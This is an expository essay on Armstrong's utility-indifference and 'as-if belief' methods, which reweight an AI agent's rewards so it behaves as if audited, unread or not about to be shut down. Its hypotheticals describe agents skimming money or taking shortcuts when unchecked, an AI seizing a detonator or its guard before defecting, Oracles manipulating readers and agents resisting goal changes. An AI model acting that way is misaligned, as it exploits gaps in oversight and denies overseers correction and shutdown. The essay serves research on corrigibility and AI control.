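# Making AI Agents Act on a Belief They Do Not Hold by Weighting Their Rewards

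## What an as-if belief is and why anyone would want one

An agent has an as-if belief when it acts as though it believed something while its own estimate of the facts stays accurate. Researchers who study how to control artificial agents treat this as a design technique. Designers leave the agent's probabilities alone and change how much it gains or loses in different circumstances, so that it behaves as though a condition they have chosen were true. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, developed the technique between 2010 and 2018, intending it for agents more capable than the people in charge of them.

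Suppose a company has an AI agent approve its expense claims. Each morning a lottery selects one claim in a hundred, and an auditor checks the selected claims after the agent has finished. The agent knows the odds but not which claims were selected. If it gains by skimming money, it will do so, because 99% of the time nobody finds out. The company could prevent this by hiring a hundred times as many auditors and checking every claim. It could also use an agent that handles every claim as if it will be audited, while still believing that the chance of an audit is 1%.

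### Worlds, utilities and evidence

The technique assumes the idealised agent of decision theory. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, this agent has a credence function, which gives a probability to each way things might be, and a utility function, which represents its goals or desires. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) has the agent assign a probability and a utility to each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out, including what the agent does and everything that follows. "Belief" here means only the probabilities that enter the agent's choices. Real trained systems do not contain two such clearly defined functions, so a result about the idealised agent does not automatically apply to them.

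In the claims office, let X be the condition "the auditor opens this claim". Reading the receipts has a utility of 8 for the agent whether or not X holds. Skimming them has a utility of 10 if X is false, because the agent gets through more claims, and 0 if X is true. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the action's utility in each world multiplied by that world's probability. If the chance of an audit is 1%, reading has an expected utility of 8 and skimming has 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9, so the agent skims. The two actions have equal expected utility when the chance of an audit is 20%, and the agent would read the receipts only if the chance were higher than that.

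The agent updates that probability as it learns. Suppose the clerks photocopy every claim on the audit list, so that 90% of listed claims reach the agent late, compared with 10% of the others. A late arrival is then nine times as probable if X is true as if it is false, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is nine. The agent's prior probability, held before the evidence, was 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. When a claim arrives late, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio to give 9 to 99. The posterior probability, held after the evidence, is therefore one in twelve, or about 8%, and the agent still skims.

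### Two routes to the same conduct

The designers could change the probability the agent assigns to an audit from 1% to 100%. This would make it a belief-altered agent, whose probabilities have changed but whose utility has not. Or they could leave the probability at 1% and make the agent's utility a constant, say 5, in every world where no auditor opens the claim. Those worlds then contribute 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 to its expected utility whatever it does, so its choice depends only on the worlds where an auditor opens the claim.

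| | Original agent (audit 1% likely) | Belief-altered agent (audit certain) | Constant utility if no audit (audit 1% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the receipts | 8.00 | 8.00 | 5.03 |
| Skim | 9.90 | 0.00 | 4.95 |

Both modified agents read the receipts. The margin in the last column is a hundredth of the margin in the column before it. This makes no difference to an ideal maximiser, but it might to a system that has to learn from noisy rewards.

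A reweighted agent has accurate beliefs, but its utility is multiplied by a weight that depends on the world it is in. In the limiting case, called effective disbelief, utility is constant wherever some event happens, so the agent acts as if that event were impossible. In a milder version, the designers could multiply utility by 100 in the audited worlds and leave the rest unchanged. Reading then scores 15.92 against 9.90 for skimming, and the agent chooses as the original agent would if it believed the chance of an audit was about 50%. That figure is the reweighted agent's as-if probability. A few lines of algebra show that the match holds for any set of actions, provided the agent cannot influence X.

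*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates effective disbelief with a coin. An agent convinced that the coin can only land tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent whose reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet does not reduce its reward in those worlds. The second agent's bets look as reckless as the first's, even though its beliefs are accurate. Likewise, the two modified agents in the claims office cannot be told apart by their choices, although the probability inside one is 100% and inside the other is 1%.

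Armstrong's first reason for changing an agent's utilities instead of its beliefs, given in the March 2015 forum post *Utility vs Probability*, was that false beliefs are dangerous to give an AI and "may not be stable". If the company writes in a 50% chance of an audit and the agent can learn the audit rate from experience, its estimate will have fallen most of the way back to 1% after a thousand claims and ten audits. If the company writes in 100%, no evidence can change the figure, and the agent has to explain 990 missing audits. Evidence does not erode a utility function in this way, because the agent uses observations to update its beliefs about the world, not its goals.

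Armstrong's later post *JFK was not assassinated* (2016) describes an agent that gives a prior probability of zero to President Kennedy's ever having been assassinated. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service home. After the shooting, it decides that the films are fake and the witnesses deluded, and it looks for a conspiracy but finds nothing. Eventually it considers a freak natural cause for the president's death more likely than a perfect, undetectable plot. From then on, it predicts the future much as everyone else does, even though it never gives up the false belief.

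An agent that keeps acting as if X still updates its beliefs on evidence. The claims agent with the constant utility raises its estimate to 8% when a claim arrives late, exactly as the original agent does, and lowers it again if a colleague mentions that the day's list was short. Only the set of worlds that can affect its choice stays fixed. The term "non-updating", defined precisely later, therefore does not mean that the agent ignores evidence.

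The argument from instability is plausible, but Armstrong made it in a parenthesis and did not prove it. A commenter under the 2015 post asked for any case in which the two routes would make an agent behave differently, which started a dispute about how such agents learn.

### Events the agent cannot rig

All of this assumes that the agent has no say in whether X happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event unriggable. Take any history *h*, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, and any two policies π and π′, meaning complete rules for choosing actions from then on. The event X is unriggable if

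P(X | *h*, π) = P(X | *h*, π′)

for every such history and every such pair. The morning lottery passes, because the list exists before the agent touches a claim. An auditor who picked out claims that looked odd would fail the test, since the agent could make a claim look odd or ordinary. Unriggable does not mean unknowable: a late arrival still shifts the agent's estimate, and the agent may go hunting for clues of that sort. Hunting changes what it knows about the list and leaves the list as it was.

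The requirement matters because reweighting gives the agent a reason to influence whether X happens, which the designers may not have intended. With the numbers above, an audited claim is worth 8 to the agent and an unaudited one only 5, so it would attract auditors if it could. If the designers had set the constant to 9, it would avoid them. In the 2010 report, Armstrong already wanted the event to be something like a quantum measurement or, failing that, a coin toss in a chaotic environment, partly so that its probability would stay fixed.

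### What the technique is for

The expense claims are a low-stakes example of the first proposed use, making an agent behave as if someone were watching. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot at the door of a concert venue that hands out wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Humans check the ID of one attendee in a hundred. A robot that maximises its ordinary reward gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. If its reward counts only in the cases that a human checks, it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. Human attention is expensive, so a method that gets the effect of full supervision from 1% of the checks would be useful.

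A second use is for Oracles, which in this literature are AIs whose only action is to answer questions. An Oracle's answers still affect the world, and a capable Oracle might choose them to manipulate its readers. Even an honest forecast can bring about the thing it forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose an Oracle that answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, the answer stays hidden and an automatic system scores it against what later happens. The Oracle can earn a reward only on those occasions. The designers want it to act on the belief that its answer goes unread, without drawing strange conclusions about anything else. In the Kennedy post, Armstrong gives this as an example of why one would want an agent to believe impossible things.

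The oldest use concerns shutdown. The 2010 report opens with an AI whose motivations its makers do not fully understand. Someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the slightest hint of defection. An AI that means to defect will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thought this would be only a "slight extra difficulty" for a very intelligent AI. But if the AI valued being blown up as much as defecting successfully, disarming the explosives would gain it nothing and could go wrong. If it did defect, it would most likely leave the detonator alone, and the person could still use it.

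Designers could try to set the two values equal directly, but they would need a definition of defection, and if they had one, they would do better to forbid defection outright. Armstrong's method instead ties the explosion to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, one result of which sets off the explosives with very high probability. The designers then add a correction to the AI's utility so that, for every possible course of events up to the measurement, the expected utility of the explosive result is adjusted to match that of the harmless one. Until the measurement, the AI therefore plans as if the explosion were not coming. The designers don't need to understand the rest of its utility function. The method only removes the AI's reason to defend itself before defecting, so the AI may still defect.

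An agent can resist a change to its goals for the same reason it resists being blown up, and a related remedy applies. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes an agent that wholeheartedly pursues one utility function until its designers swap it for another, then pursues the second in the same way, and gains nothing by blocking or hurrying the swap. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a seamless transition, in which the agent acts as though it did not anticipate the change. They achieve it by giving the agent a compensatory reward at the moment of the swap, rather than by scaling its utility by world. They call both approaches indifference methods, which change an agent's reward so that it no longer cares whether some event happens. Researchers are still working on the underlying problem. Thornley, who uses decision theory to design and train artificial agents, calls the shutdown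 problem a prime candidate for that treatment.

### From the 2010 report to the 2017 papers

The idea's busiest year after the 2010 report was 2015. Armstrong came back from a two-day solitary "AI control retreat" with sixteen main ideas, which he began posting that March and indexed under the title *New(ish) AI control ideas*. Several dealt with making an agent act on events it knew to be wildly improbable. *Utility vs Probability*, posted on 27 March, treated these and the 2010 method as special cases of scaling utility. *Forum Digest* (2015), a survey of the discussion up to 21 March, lists a post by Benja Fallenstein arguing that Armstrong's indifference amounts to shifting the agent's probabilities after all, and that the agent will do stupid things as a result. It also lists the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Fallenstein, Armstrong, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which examined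 a version of utility indifference among other ways to get an agent to accept shutdown. None of the proposals it considered met all the requirements it set out. By June 2017 there were enough variants for Armstrong to gather them in a post called *All the indifference designs*. His two papers with Xavier O'Rourke, of the Australian National University, followed at the end of that year. The Oracle paper reports a small experiment with a simple neural network. The paper on indifference methods, last revised in June 2018, is purely theoretical and proves that an agent with constant utility wherever an unriggable event happens behaves exactly like one that thinks the event impossible.

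## How weighting utility imitates a change of belief

Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem covers the extreme case of an agent that acts as if an event could not happen. A shorter proof, which uses only the definition of expected utility, covers an agent that acts as if an event X were more likely than it is. *Utility vs Probability* gives this proof for an agent choosing between two actions, *a* and *b*, neither of which affects the probability of X.

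### Doubling the odds or doubling the utility

Write u(*a* | X) for the expected utility of action *a* in the worlds where X holds, and u(*a* | not-X) for its expected utility in the rest. Overall, the expected utility of *a* is

u(*a*) = P(X) u(*a* | X) + P(not-X) u(*a* | not-X)

and the same formula with *b* in place of *a* gives u(*b*). The agent's choice depends only on the difference between the two. Let d(X) be the amount by which *a* beats *b* where X holds, that is, u(*a* | X) − u(*b* | X), and let d(not-X) be the same quantity where X does not hold. Subtracting gives

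u(*a*) − u(*b*) = P(X) d(X) + P(not-X) d(not-X)

The agent takes *a* if this difference is positive and *b* if it is negative. The subtraction simplifies this way only because P(X) does not depend on the agent's action.

Now suppose the designers double the odds the agent gives to X, from P(X) : P(not-X) to 2P(X) : P(not-X). The two new numbers add up to more than 1, so to turn them back into probabilities the designers divide both by their sum, Ω = 2P(X) + P(not-X). For this belief-altered agent, the difference between the actions is

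[2P(X) d(X) + P(not-X) d(not-X)] / Ω

Suppose instead that they leave the probabilities alone and double the agent's utility in every world where X holds. That doubles d(X) and leaves d(not-X) as it was, so the difference becomes

2P(X) d(X) + P(not-X) d(not-X)

The last two expressions differ only in that one is divided by Ω, which is positive and the same for every action. Dividing by a positive number cannot turn a gain into a loss, so the two agents make the same choices. The factor of 2 multiplies the probability in one case and the utility in the other, but the agent uses only the product of probability and utility.

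Any positive weight *k* can replace the 2. The reweighted agent then acts as if the odds of X were *k* times what it knows them to be, and its as-if probability is

*k*P(X) / [*k*P(X) + P(not-X)]

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of *k* would multiply the original agent's odds by the same factor. In the claims office, a late arrival is nine times as probable for an audited claim as for an unaudited one. A weight of nine on the audited worlds therefore makes the agent treat a claim it has no clues about as the original agent would treat a late claim, which it gives a one-in-twelve chance of being audited. Designers can also leave utility unchanged where X holds and divide it by *k* everywhere else. This is the same utility function on a smaller scale, and it avoids enormous numbers.

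Armstrong gave another reason for changing utilities instead of probabilities in the discussion under *Utility vs Probability*. Someone who changes one probability has to adjust many others to keep them consistent, a problem that scaling utility cannot cause. Suppose the company raised the claims agent's probability of an audit from 1% to 50% but left its probability of "audited and late" at 0.9%. The agent would then think that fewer than 2% of audited claims arrive late, compared with 10% of the others, and would take lateness as a sign that the claim would not be audited.

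But a properly made change of belief can't do this either. A commenter replied that the normal way to make X more likely is to multiply the probability of every world where X is true by the same factor, which amounts to observing evidence for X. The audited worlds then keep their relative probabilities, so 90% of them still contain a late claim. The need for consistency is therefore a reason to avoid careless changes of belief, but not a reason to change utilities instead of probabilities.

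### A shortcut and a rare check

Suppose an agent can do a task carefully or take a shortcut, and somebody checks the work 1% of the time. The shortcut scores 1 if nobody checks and -10 if somebody does. Careful work scores 0 either way.

With its original utility, the agent expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 from the shortcut, and takes it. If the checked worlds are given a weight of 100, the loss of 10 becomes 1,000, the shortcut's expected utility falls to 0.99 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, and the agent works carefully. The agent switches from the shortcut to careful work at a weight of *k* = 9.9, where 0.99 = 0.1 × *k*.

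| Weight on checked worlds | As-if probability of a check | Shortcut's score, reweighted agent | Shortcut's score, belief-altered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 9.9 | 9.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50.3% | −9.01 | −4.53 |
| 9,801 | 99% | −979.11 | −9.89 |

The last column uses the agent's original utility and the as-if probability of a check from the same row. The two scores always have the same sign, but they differ in size by the normalising factor, which is 1.99 for a weight of 100.

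To find the weight that produces a chosen as-if probability, the designers multiply the odds they want by the actual odds against X. The row for 9,801 uses an as-if probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. The actual odds against a check are also 99 to 1, so the weight is 99 × 99 = 9,801. Rarer checks need larger weights, and if somebody checked only one case in ten thousand, the same as-if probability would need a weight of nearly a million.

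No finite weight raises the as-if probability to 100%, so the agent will still take a shortcut if the gain is large enough. At a weight of 100, the agent refuses a shortcut that gains 1 when nobody checks, but it would accept one that gained 11, because 0.99 × 11 is more than the expected loss of 10. Designers who choose a finite weight therefore need a rough idea of how much the agent could gain when nobody checks.

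### Any weight on any world

Designers need not stop at one condition. They could give a weight of 100 to worlds where an outside firm does the audit, 10 to worlds where a colleague does it, and 1 to the rest. Let *k*(*w*) be the positive weight on world *w*, and P(*w* | *a*) the probability of that world if the agent takes action *a*. The reweighted agent scores each action by the sum

Σ P(*w* | *a*) *k*(*w*) u(*w*)

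over all worlds. Let A(*a*) be the average weight the agent expects if it takes *a*, which is the sum of P(*w* | *a*) *k*(*w*). A belief-altered agent that gives each world the probability *k*(*w*)P(*w* | *a*) / A(*a*) scores the action at the reweighted agent's figure divided by A(*a*). If A(*a*) is the same for every action, both agents rank all the actions in the same order.

This argument works for any number of actions. One reader of *Utility vs Probability* suspected that the method would have problems with more than two. Someone pointed out in reply that the new utility function is defined without mentioning actions, so the method works the same way however many there are.

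The average weight, A(*a*), is the reason the agent must be unable to influence X. With a weight of *k* where X holds and 1 elsewhere, A(*a*) is *k*P(X | *a*) + P(not-X | *a*). Unless *k* is 1, this is the same for every action only if P(X | *a*) is too. An action that made a check more likely would raise the average weight. The two agents could then rank the actions differently, and the ranking could depend on where the designers had put zero on the utility scale before multiplying. The choice of zero makes no difference when the agent cannot influence X.

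The probabilities in these formulas are the agent's own. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its environment, and add that if its model is wrong, the designers must apply the methods to that model. A tamper-proof audit lottery is therefore not enough if the agent believes it can influence the draw. If it wrongly believed that claims filed before nine o'clock are never drawn, it would see filing early as a way to change X, and its average weight would vary with when it chose to file.

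An expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, so changing either can lead to the same choice. The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who at first think that research on AI alignment has a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The research is then worth an expected 100,000 lives, fewer than their money could save elsewhere. Later they both switch to funding it, April because she now puts the chance of success at 10%, and Autumn because she values success more, though her estimate of the chance hasn't changed. For the research to have the same expected utility for both of them, Autumn would have to value success 10,000 times as highly as before.

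A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* recalled a stronger claim from Bernardo and Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory*, that the utility and probability functions form a single whole and any division between them is arbitrary. This is right for predicting the kind of choices considered so far, although economists have found conditions under which the two functions can be told apart from choices. The division is not arbitrary for a designer, because the agent also learns, and learning updates the probabilities.

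### When an event stops counting altogether

Dividing utility in the unchecked worlds by larger and larger weights brings it closer to zero. In the limit it is zero, whatever the agent does there. *Utility vs Probability* derives the earlier indifference methods this way, multiplying by zero to send the odds of an event to zero or infinity. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove the limiting case directly in their Theorem 13, for an agent that acts and observes over many turns.

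By the end, such an agent has a complete history H, a record of everything it observed and did. A reward function R gives each complete history a number. Let Z be the event that the agent should treat as impossible, for example "nobody checks this task". The indicator I(H) is 1 if H shows that Z happened and 0 if H shows that it did not. If H shows neither, for example because the agent never found out whether anyone checked, I(H) is the probability of Z given H.

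The theorem requires Z to be unriggable. It compares a belief-altered agent that maximises R while treating Z as impossible with an agent that has accurate beliefs and maximises

R′ = *c* I + (1 − I) R

for some constant *c*. The new reward equals R if Z does not happen and *c* if it does. According to the theorem, the two agents behave the same way.

To prove it, suppose that both agents have seen the partial history *h* and are considering a policy π. The belief-altered agent multiplies the probability of each complete history by 1 − I(H), which removes whatever share of it belongs to Z, and then divides by the total that is left. That total is the probability of not-Z, and since Z is unriggable it does not depend on π. The agent therefore values the policy at

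V(π) = Σ R(H) (1 − I(H)) P(H | *h*, π) / P(not-Z | *h*)

where the sum runs over complete histories. The agent with accurate beliefs takes the ordinary expected value of R′, and splitting that sum at the plus sign gives

V′(π) = *c* P(Z | *h*) + P(not-Z | *h*) V(π)

The term containing *c* and the number multiplying V(π) are the same for every policy. Going from V to V′ therefore rescales and shifts the values but leaves the policies in the same order. The same policies are best for both agents, which proves the theorem. If several policies tie for best, the agents may still pick different ones.

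In the claims office, for example, changing the constant from 5 to 500 would raise the scores for reading and skimming by the same amount.

The proof holds for every partial history *h*, so the two agents keep agreeing as observations come in, as long as not-Z still has nonzero probability. If the agents became certain that Z had happened, the formula for the belief-altered agent would divide by zero, and the utility-weighted agent would receive *c* whatever it did.

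It also explains the reckless bets against heads. Suppose a bet pays 1 on tails and loses L on heads. The agent that thinks heads impossible expects to gain 1, and the agent whose reward is fixed on heads expects to gain ½ if the coin is fair. Neither calculation includes L, so both agents accept the bet however large L is. Even if the coin landed heads 999 times in 1,000, the second agent, whose beliefs are accurate, would expect to gain 0.001 and would accept.

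An agent with a finite weight accepts the bet only if L is small enough. For example, if the coin is fair and the agent's utility counts 100 times as much on tails, L must be below 100.

Fixing the utility of the unchecked worlds solves the larger-temptation problem in the shortcut example. The agent now refuses the shortcut however much it would gain when nobody checks, because neither gains nor losses in those worlds affect its score. For the same reason, it would accept a side deal that earns it a hundredth of a point if somebody checks and loses it a million points if nobody does, even though it assigns a 99% probability to nobody checking. Designers who care what happens in unchecked cases have to rely on careful conduct carrying over from checked ones, as it does when the agent cannot tell the two apart and has no way to make its actions depend on which kind it is in.

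### Utilities that depend only on outcomes

Weighting rewards lets the designers value the same outcome differently in different worlds. For example, a reward for correct paperwork may count 100 times as much when an auditor is looking. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow for this by defining rewards on complete histories, a definition they call non-standard. The designers have less freedom if an agent's utility depends only on the final outcome, such as how much money it ends up with, and a long comment under *Utility vs Probability* shows how much less.

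In the comment, an agent has two possible actions, *n* settings it might be in and *m* possible outcomes. A setting is a fixed rule giving the probability of each outcome for each action. It does not specify what the agent does, so it is not a world in the full sense. The agent has a prior probability *p*ᵢ for each setting, makes an observation that gives evidence about which setting it is in, chooses an action, and gets an outcome that it values by a utility function *u*.

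Let M be a matrix with a row for each setting and a column for each outcome. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of outcome *j* under action 1 minus its probability under action 0, in setting *i*. Multiplying M by the list of utilities gives one number per setting, (M*u*)ᵢ, which is how much better action 1 is than action 0 in that setting. If *l*ᵢ is the probability of the observation in setting *i*, Bayes' rule makes the agent's new probability for that setting proportional to *p*ᵢ*l*ᵢ. It therefore takes action 1 when

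Σ *l*ᵢ *p*ᵢ (M*u*)ᵢ

is positive. The observation affects only the *l*ᵢ. Everything else about the agent's conduct, after any observation whatever, depends on the *n* products *p*ᵢ(M*u*)ᵢ, each of which is a prior probability multiplied by a difference in utility.

For the shortcut, the products of probability and utility are 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1 when somebody is checking and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 when nobody is. A clue that is more than 9.9 times as probable when somebody is checking than when nobody is makes the sum negative, so even the original agent then works carefully. A weight on utility changes the agent's behavior at the same threshold of 9.9.

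Suppose now that the agent has the prior *p*′ and the designers want it to behave like an agent with the prior *p* and the utility *u*. They need a new utility *u*′ for which the products match in every setting:

(M*u*′)ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ / *p*′ᵢ) (M*u*)ᵢ

The ratio of the two priors acts as the weight on setting *i*. A suitable *u*′ is guaranteed to exist if two conditions hold. First, *p*′ must not be zero where *p* is positive, since no utility, however large, makes an agent act on a setting to which it gives no probability. Second, the rows of M must be linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, so that some choice of utilities will produce any list of differences the designers want.

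The rows can be independent only if there are more outcomes than settings, because each row is the difference between two probability distributions and its entries therefore add up to zero. An agent that distinguishes many settings but cares about only a few outcomes fails this condition. According to the comment, the condition should hold in most practical cases because there will be more possible worlds than outcomes, but the condition requires the reverse.

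The shortcut example meets this condition. It has two settings, checked and unchecked, and three outcomes: careful work, an undetected shortcut and a detected one. To get the effect of a weight of 100, the designers need only raise the penalty for being caught from 10 to 1,000, much as lawmakers might set a heavy fine for an offence that inspectors rarely detect.

Weighting utility cannot imitate a change of belief about a fair coin if the weights depend only on whether the agent wins or loses. Suppose an agent must bet on heads or tails, and its designers want it to bet as if tails had a probability of 90% while it still believes the coin is fair. Whatever values they give to winning and losing, what the agent gains by betting on tails rather than heads when the coin lands tails equals what it loses when the coin lands heads. Because the agent considers both results equally likely, it is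 indifferent between the bets. The designers can solve this by valuing wins and losses nine times as much when the coin lands tails as when it lands heads. There are then four outcomes instead of two, and whatever calculates the agent's reward needs a record of how the coin landed.

The comment also discusses the reverse, copying a change of utility with a change of belief, which is not always possible. Probabilities are never negative, so changing them makes a setting count for more or less but does not alter which action is better in it. For example, an agent might value careful work for its own sake and do it even when certain that nobody is checking. No prior probability of a check makes the original agent behave this way after every observation, because it takes the shortcut once it becomes certain that nobody is checking. The comment mentions a possible workaround, making some possible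 worlds observationally equivalent, but does not develop it.

A reader of *Utility vs Probability* raised the same question out of concern about how people judge others. If utilities and beliefs are interchangeable, people could describe any agent with different values as having the correct values but false beliefs, and then insist on correcting its mistakes. The reply was "Not easily", because it is hard to turn a maximiser of some complicated utility into a minimiser of it "without redefining the entire universe".

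Reweighting has the same limitation. It can make an agent always behave as it would if somebody were checking, but this helps only if the agent behaves well when it is sure of a check. A positive weight scales an agent's preferences in a world without reversing them, so the result always matches some change of belief. If the shortcut had also gained 1 in the checked worlds, because the inspectors could not recognise it, a weight of 100 would have raised its score from 1 to 1.99.

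## What learning does to the weights

Armstrong used a coin to explain how changing an agent's utilities differs from changing its probabilities. Suppose designers want an AI to act as if a fair coin had a 2/3 chance of landing heads. They could give it a prior of 2/3, but the more the AI studied the coin and the physics of tossing, the closer its estimate would come to 1/2. If they instead doubled its reward in the worlds where the coin lands heads, it would keep acting as if the chance were 2/3, even after huge amounts of data. Armstrong concluded that the two methods match only in the extreme case where designers set the probability or the utility of one event to zero.

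The prior does wear away as he described. A beta distribution is a standard way to represent uncertainty about a coin's bias, its long-run chance of heads. An agent with the distribution Beta(*a*, *b*) gives heads a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) on the next toss, and it adds 1 to *a* for every head it sees and 1 to *b* for every tail. Beta(2, 1) therefore starts at 2/3. After 500 heads and 500 tails, it becomes Beta(502, 501), and the probability of heads falls to 502/1003, or about 0.5005. An agent that began by considering every bias equally likely would also have Beta(2, 1) after seeing a single head, so the designers have in effect added one imaginary head to the record, which makes little difference after 1,000 real tosses.

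### Christiano's question

In the discussion under *Utility vs Probability*, a commenter argued that the two methods give "100% identical results", at least for beliefs uncorrelated with the agent's own behaviour. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked why Armstrong then called one method dangerous and the other fine. Armstrong wrote a post in response, naming Christiano at the start.

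Armstrong first answered that, in the extreme case, an agent that thinks "I am in an impossible world" seemed to him more dangerous than one that thinks "I am in a world I cannot improve or worsen". He then admitted that his real reason was less definite. Every suggestion he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail, so changing utilities felt safer. Christiano replied that if the two proposals do the same thing in every case, it is very unlikely that one is safe and the other dangerous. If weighting utility avoided some failure of false beliefs, the proposals would differ in that case, and Armstrong ought to be able to describe it. Armstrong later raised the problem of keeping related probabilities consistent, but he now suspected that changing a prior might be equivalent to changing the utility.

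The coin example compares a prior on the coin's bias with a utility weight on how one toss lands. The bias and the toss result are different events, so the example only resembles the case Christiano was asking for.

### The bias and the toss

Suppose an agent starts out considering every bias of a coin (its probability of landing heads) equally likely, watches 1,000 tosses, and then bets on the next one. Its designers can favour heads by multiplying the probability of each bias by twice that bias, which changes the agent's prior to Beta(2, 1). Alternatively, they can double the probability of every world in which the toss it will bet on lands heads, and then normalise. Either change raises the initial probability of heads on that toss from 1/2 to 2/3.

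The designers can also apply either factor to the agent's utility, by doubling it in worlds where the toss lands heads or by multiplying it in each world by twice the coin's bias there. The table gives the agent's as-if probability of heads on the next toss after it has seen 500 heads and 500 tails.

| | Factor on the coin's bias | Factor on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| In the prior | 0.5005 | 0.6667 |
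| In the utility | 0.5005 | 0.6667 |

The rows are the same, so Christiano was right that the agent makes the same choices whether the designers change the prior or the utility. A weight on utility can also lose its effect if the designers attach it to something the agent will learn about.

A factor affects an agent's choices only while worlds with different factors are still possible. After a thousand tosses, the agent knows the coin's bias almost exactly, and the biases that remain plausible all have a factor close to 1. But it still doesn't know how the next toss will land, so the remaining worlds are split evenly between those with heads, which count double, and those with tails. Once the coin lands, that factor stops affecting choices too, because every world still possible has the same one.

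This also explains why the agent stopped believing the company's false audit rate of 50% as it gained experience, because the company had changed the agent's opinion of the rate. Suppose the company had instead multiplied by 99 the probability of every world in which an auditor opens the next claim. The agent would still learn that the rate is about 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the factor would still raise the odds of an audit for that claim to about even.

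### A constant offset

With a weight of *k*, true odds of *o* become as-if odds of *k* × *o*. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of L multiplies both by L. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(as-if odds) = log(*k*) + log(true odds)

Evidence changes the last term but not log(*k*). A weight is "non-updating" in the sense that the as-if odds stay *k* times the true odds, whatever the agent learns. The as-if probability still changes. If an agent with doubled utility on heads learns that the coin lands heads with probability 1/4, the true odds of heads are 1 to 3 and the as-if odds are 2 to 3, so it acts as if the probability were 0.4. If it learns that the probability is 1/3, it acts as if the coin were fair. Armstrong's agent stays at 2/3 only because the data keep confirming that the true chance is 1/2.

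Designers can choose too small a weight if they forget that the agent's as-if probability changes with the evidence it sees. In the claims office, a weight of 100 on the audited worlds gives an as-if probability of about 50%, well above the 20% needed to make the agent read the receipts. But claims that are not on the audit list are nine times as likely to arrive on time as claims that are. When a claim arrives on time, the as-if probability falls to about 10%, and the agent skims. Since 89% of all claims arrive on time, the weight changes the agent's conduct on only about one claim in nine. A weight of 223 would be enough to make it read the receipts for claims that arrive on time too. Designers have to choose a weight large enough to work even after the agent sees the strongest evidence it might come across that a claim is not on the audit list.

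A weight also changes how much reward the agent will give up to learn more. Suppose the agent could give up some reward to see the audit list before handling a claim it has no clues about. On the scale where reading the receipts is worth 8, the original agent would give up at most 0.08, because it skims anyway and the list would save it from being caught only one time in a hundred. With a weight of 100, the agent reads the receipts if it has not seen the list. Seeing the list would let it skim safely 99% of the time, so it would give up as much as 0.995. A belief-altered agent that puts the chance of an audit at about 50% would give up the same amount.

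An agent with constant utility in the unaudited worlds would gain nothing by finding out whether the claim is on the list. It already acts as if the claim is listed, and learning otherwise would only show it that its choice makes no difference. The weight is in effect infinite in this limiting case, so the as-if probability of X stays at 100% unless X is ruled out with certainty, though the agent may behave strangely once the evidence has almost ruled X out. It still learns about everything else that matters in audited worlds, such as which receipts are forged.

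Trading a higher probability for a smaller prize does not have this stability. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* considers a founder who would feel more comfortable believing in a 90% chance of making $1 billion than in a 10% chance of making $9 billion. Both have an expected profit of $900 million. Suppose the first customers walk away, which is nine times as probable if the company is going to fail. The 10% chance becomes 1 in 82, and the expected profit falls to about $110 million. The 90% chance becomes 50%, and the expected profit is still $500 million. One of the post's reasons against using wrong probabilities in real life is that "you can no longer use evidence the same way." The founder's two beliefs are not equivalent in the way a weighted utility and a changed prior are, because a weight on success would scale everything the founder could gain or lose in the worlds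 where the company would succeed, including the salary from taking a job instead.

### The follow-up post

Armstrong answered Christiano at greater length on 9 November 2015, in *Utility, probability and false beliefs*. The post compares three of the ways he had found to make an agent act on chosen odds for a future event X. Once the designers have converted the weights, all three lead to the same choices as long as the probability of X never changes, but the choices differ when the agent learns something about X.

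The reweighted agent already described gets what Armstrong calls a "one-off" shift in the odds and then updates normally. A fixed-odds agent instead estimates how well an action would do if X held and if X did not, then combines the two estimates in a set ratio, without using the probability of X. With a ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of heads, it values a contract that pays out on heads at twice the price of one that pays out on tails, even after it has observed the coin land tails a thousand times.

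The remaining agent, which can be called the cut-off agent, accurately estimates everything that leads up to X and applies the set ratio only to X itself, whatever the history before it. Armstrong assumes that this history "screens off" everything earlier, meaning that once the agent knows the history, neither past evidence nor its own action gives any more information about how likely X is.

To show the difference, Armstrong imagines that someone picks one of two very unfair coins and tosses it. Suppose that coin A lands heads 99% of the time and coin B 1% of the time, and that each is equally likely to be picked. The designers want odds of 2 to 1 in favour of heads. Before the toss, a witness reports that coin B was picked. The witness is nine times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. The table gives the probabilities each agent acts on before and after hearing the report.

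| | Coin A, before | Coin A, after | Heads, before | Heads, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 50% | 10% | 50% | 11% |
| Reweighted agent | 66% | 18% | 67% | 19% |
| Fixed-odds agent | 66% | 61% | 67% | 67% |
| Cut-off agent | 50% | 10% | 67% | 67% |

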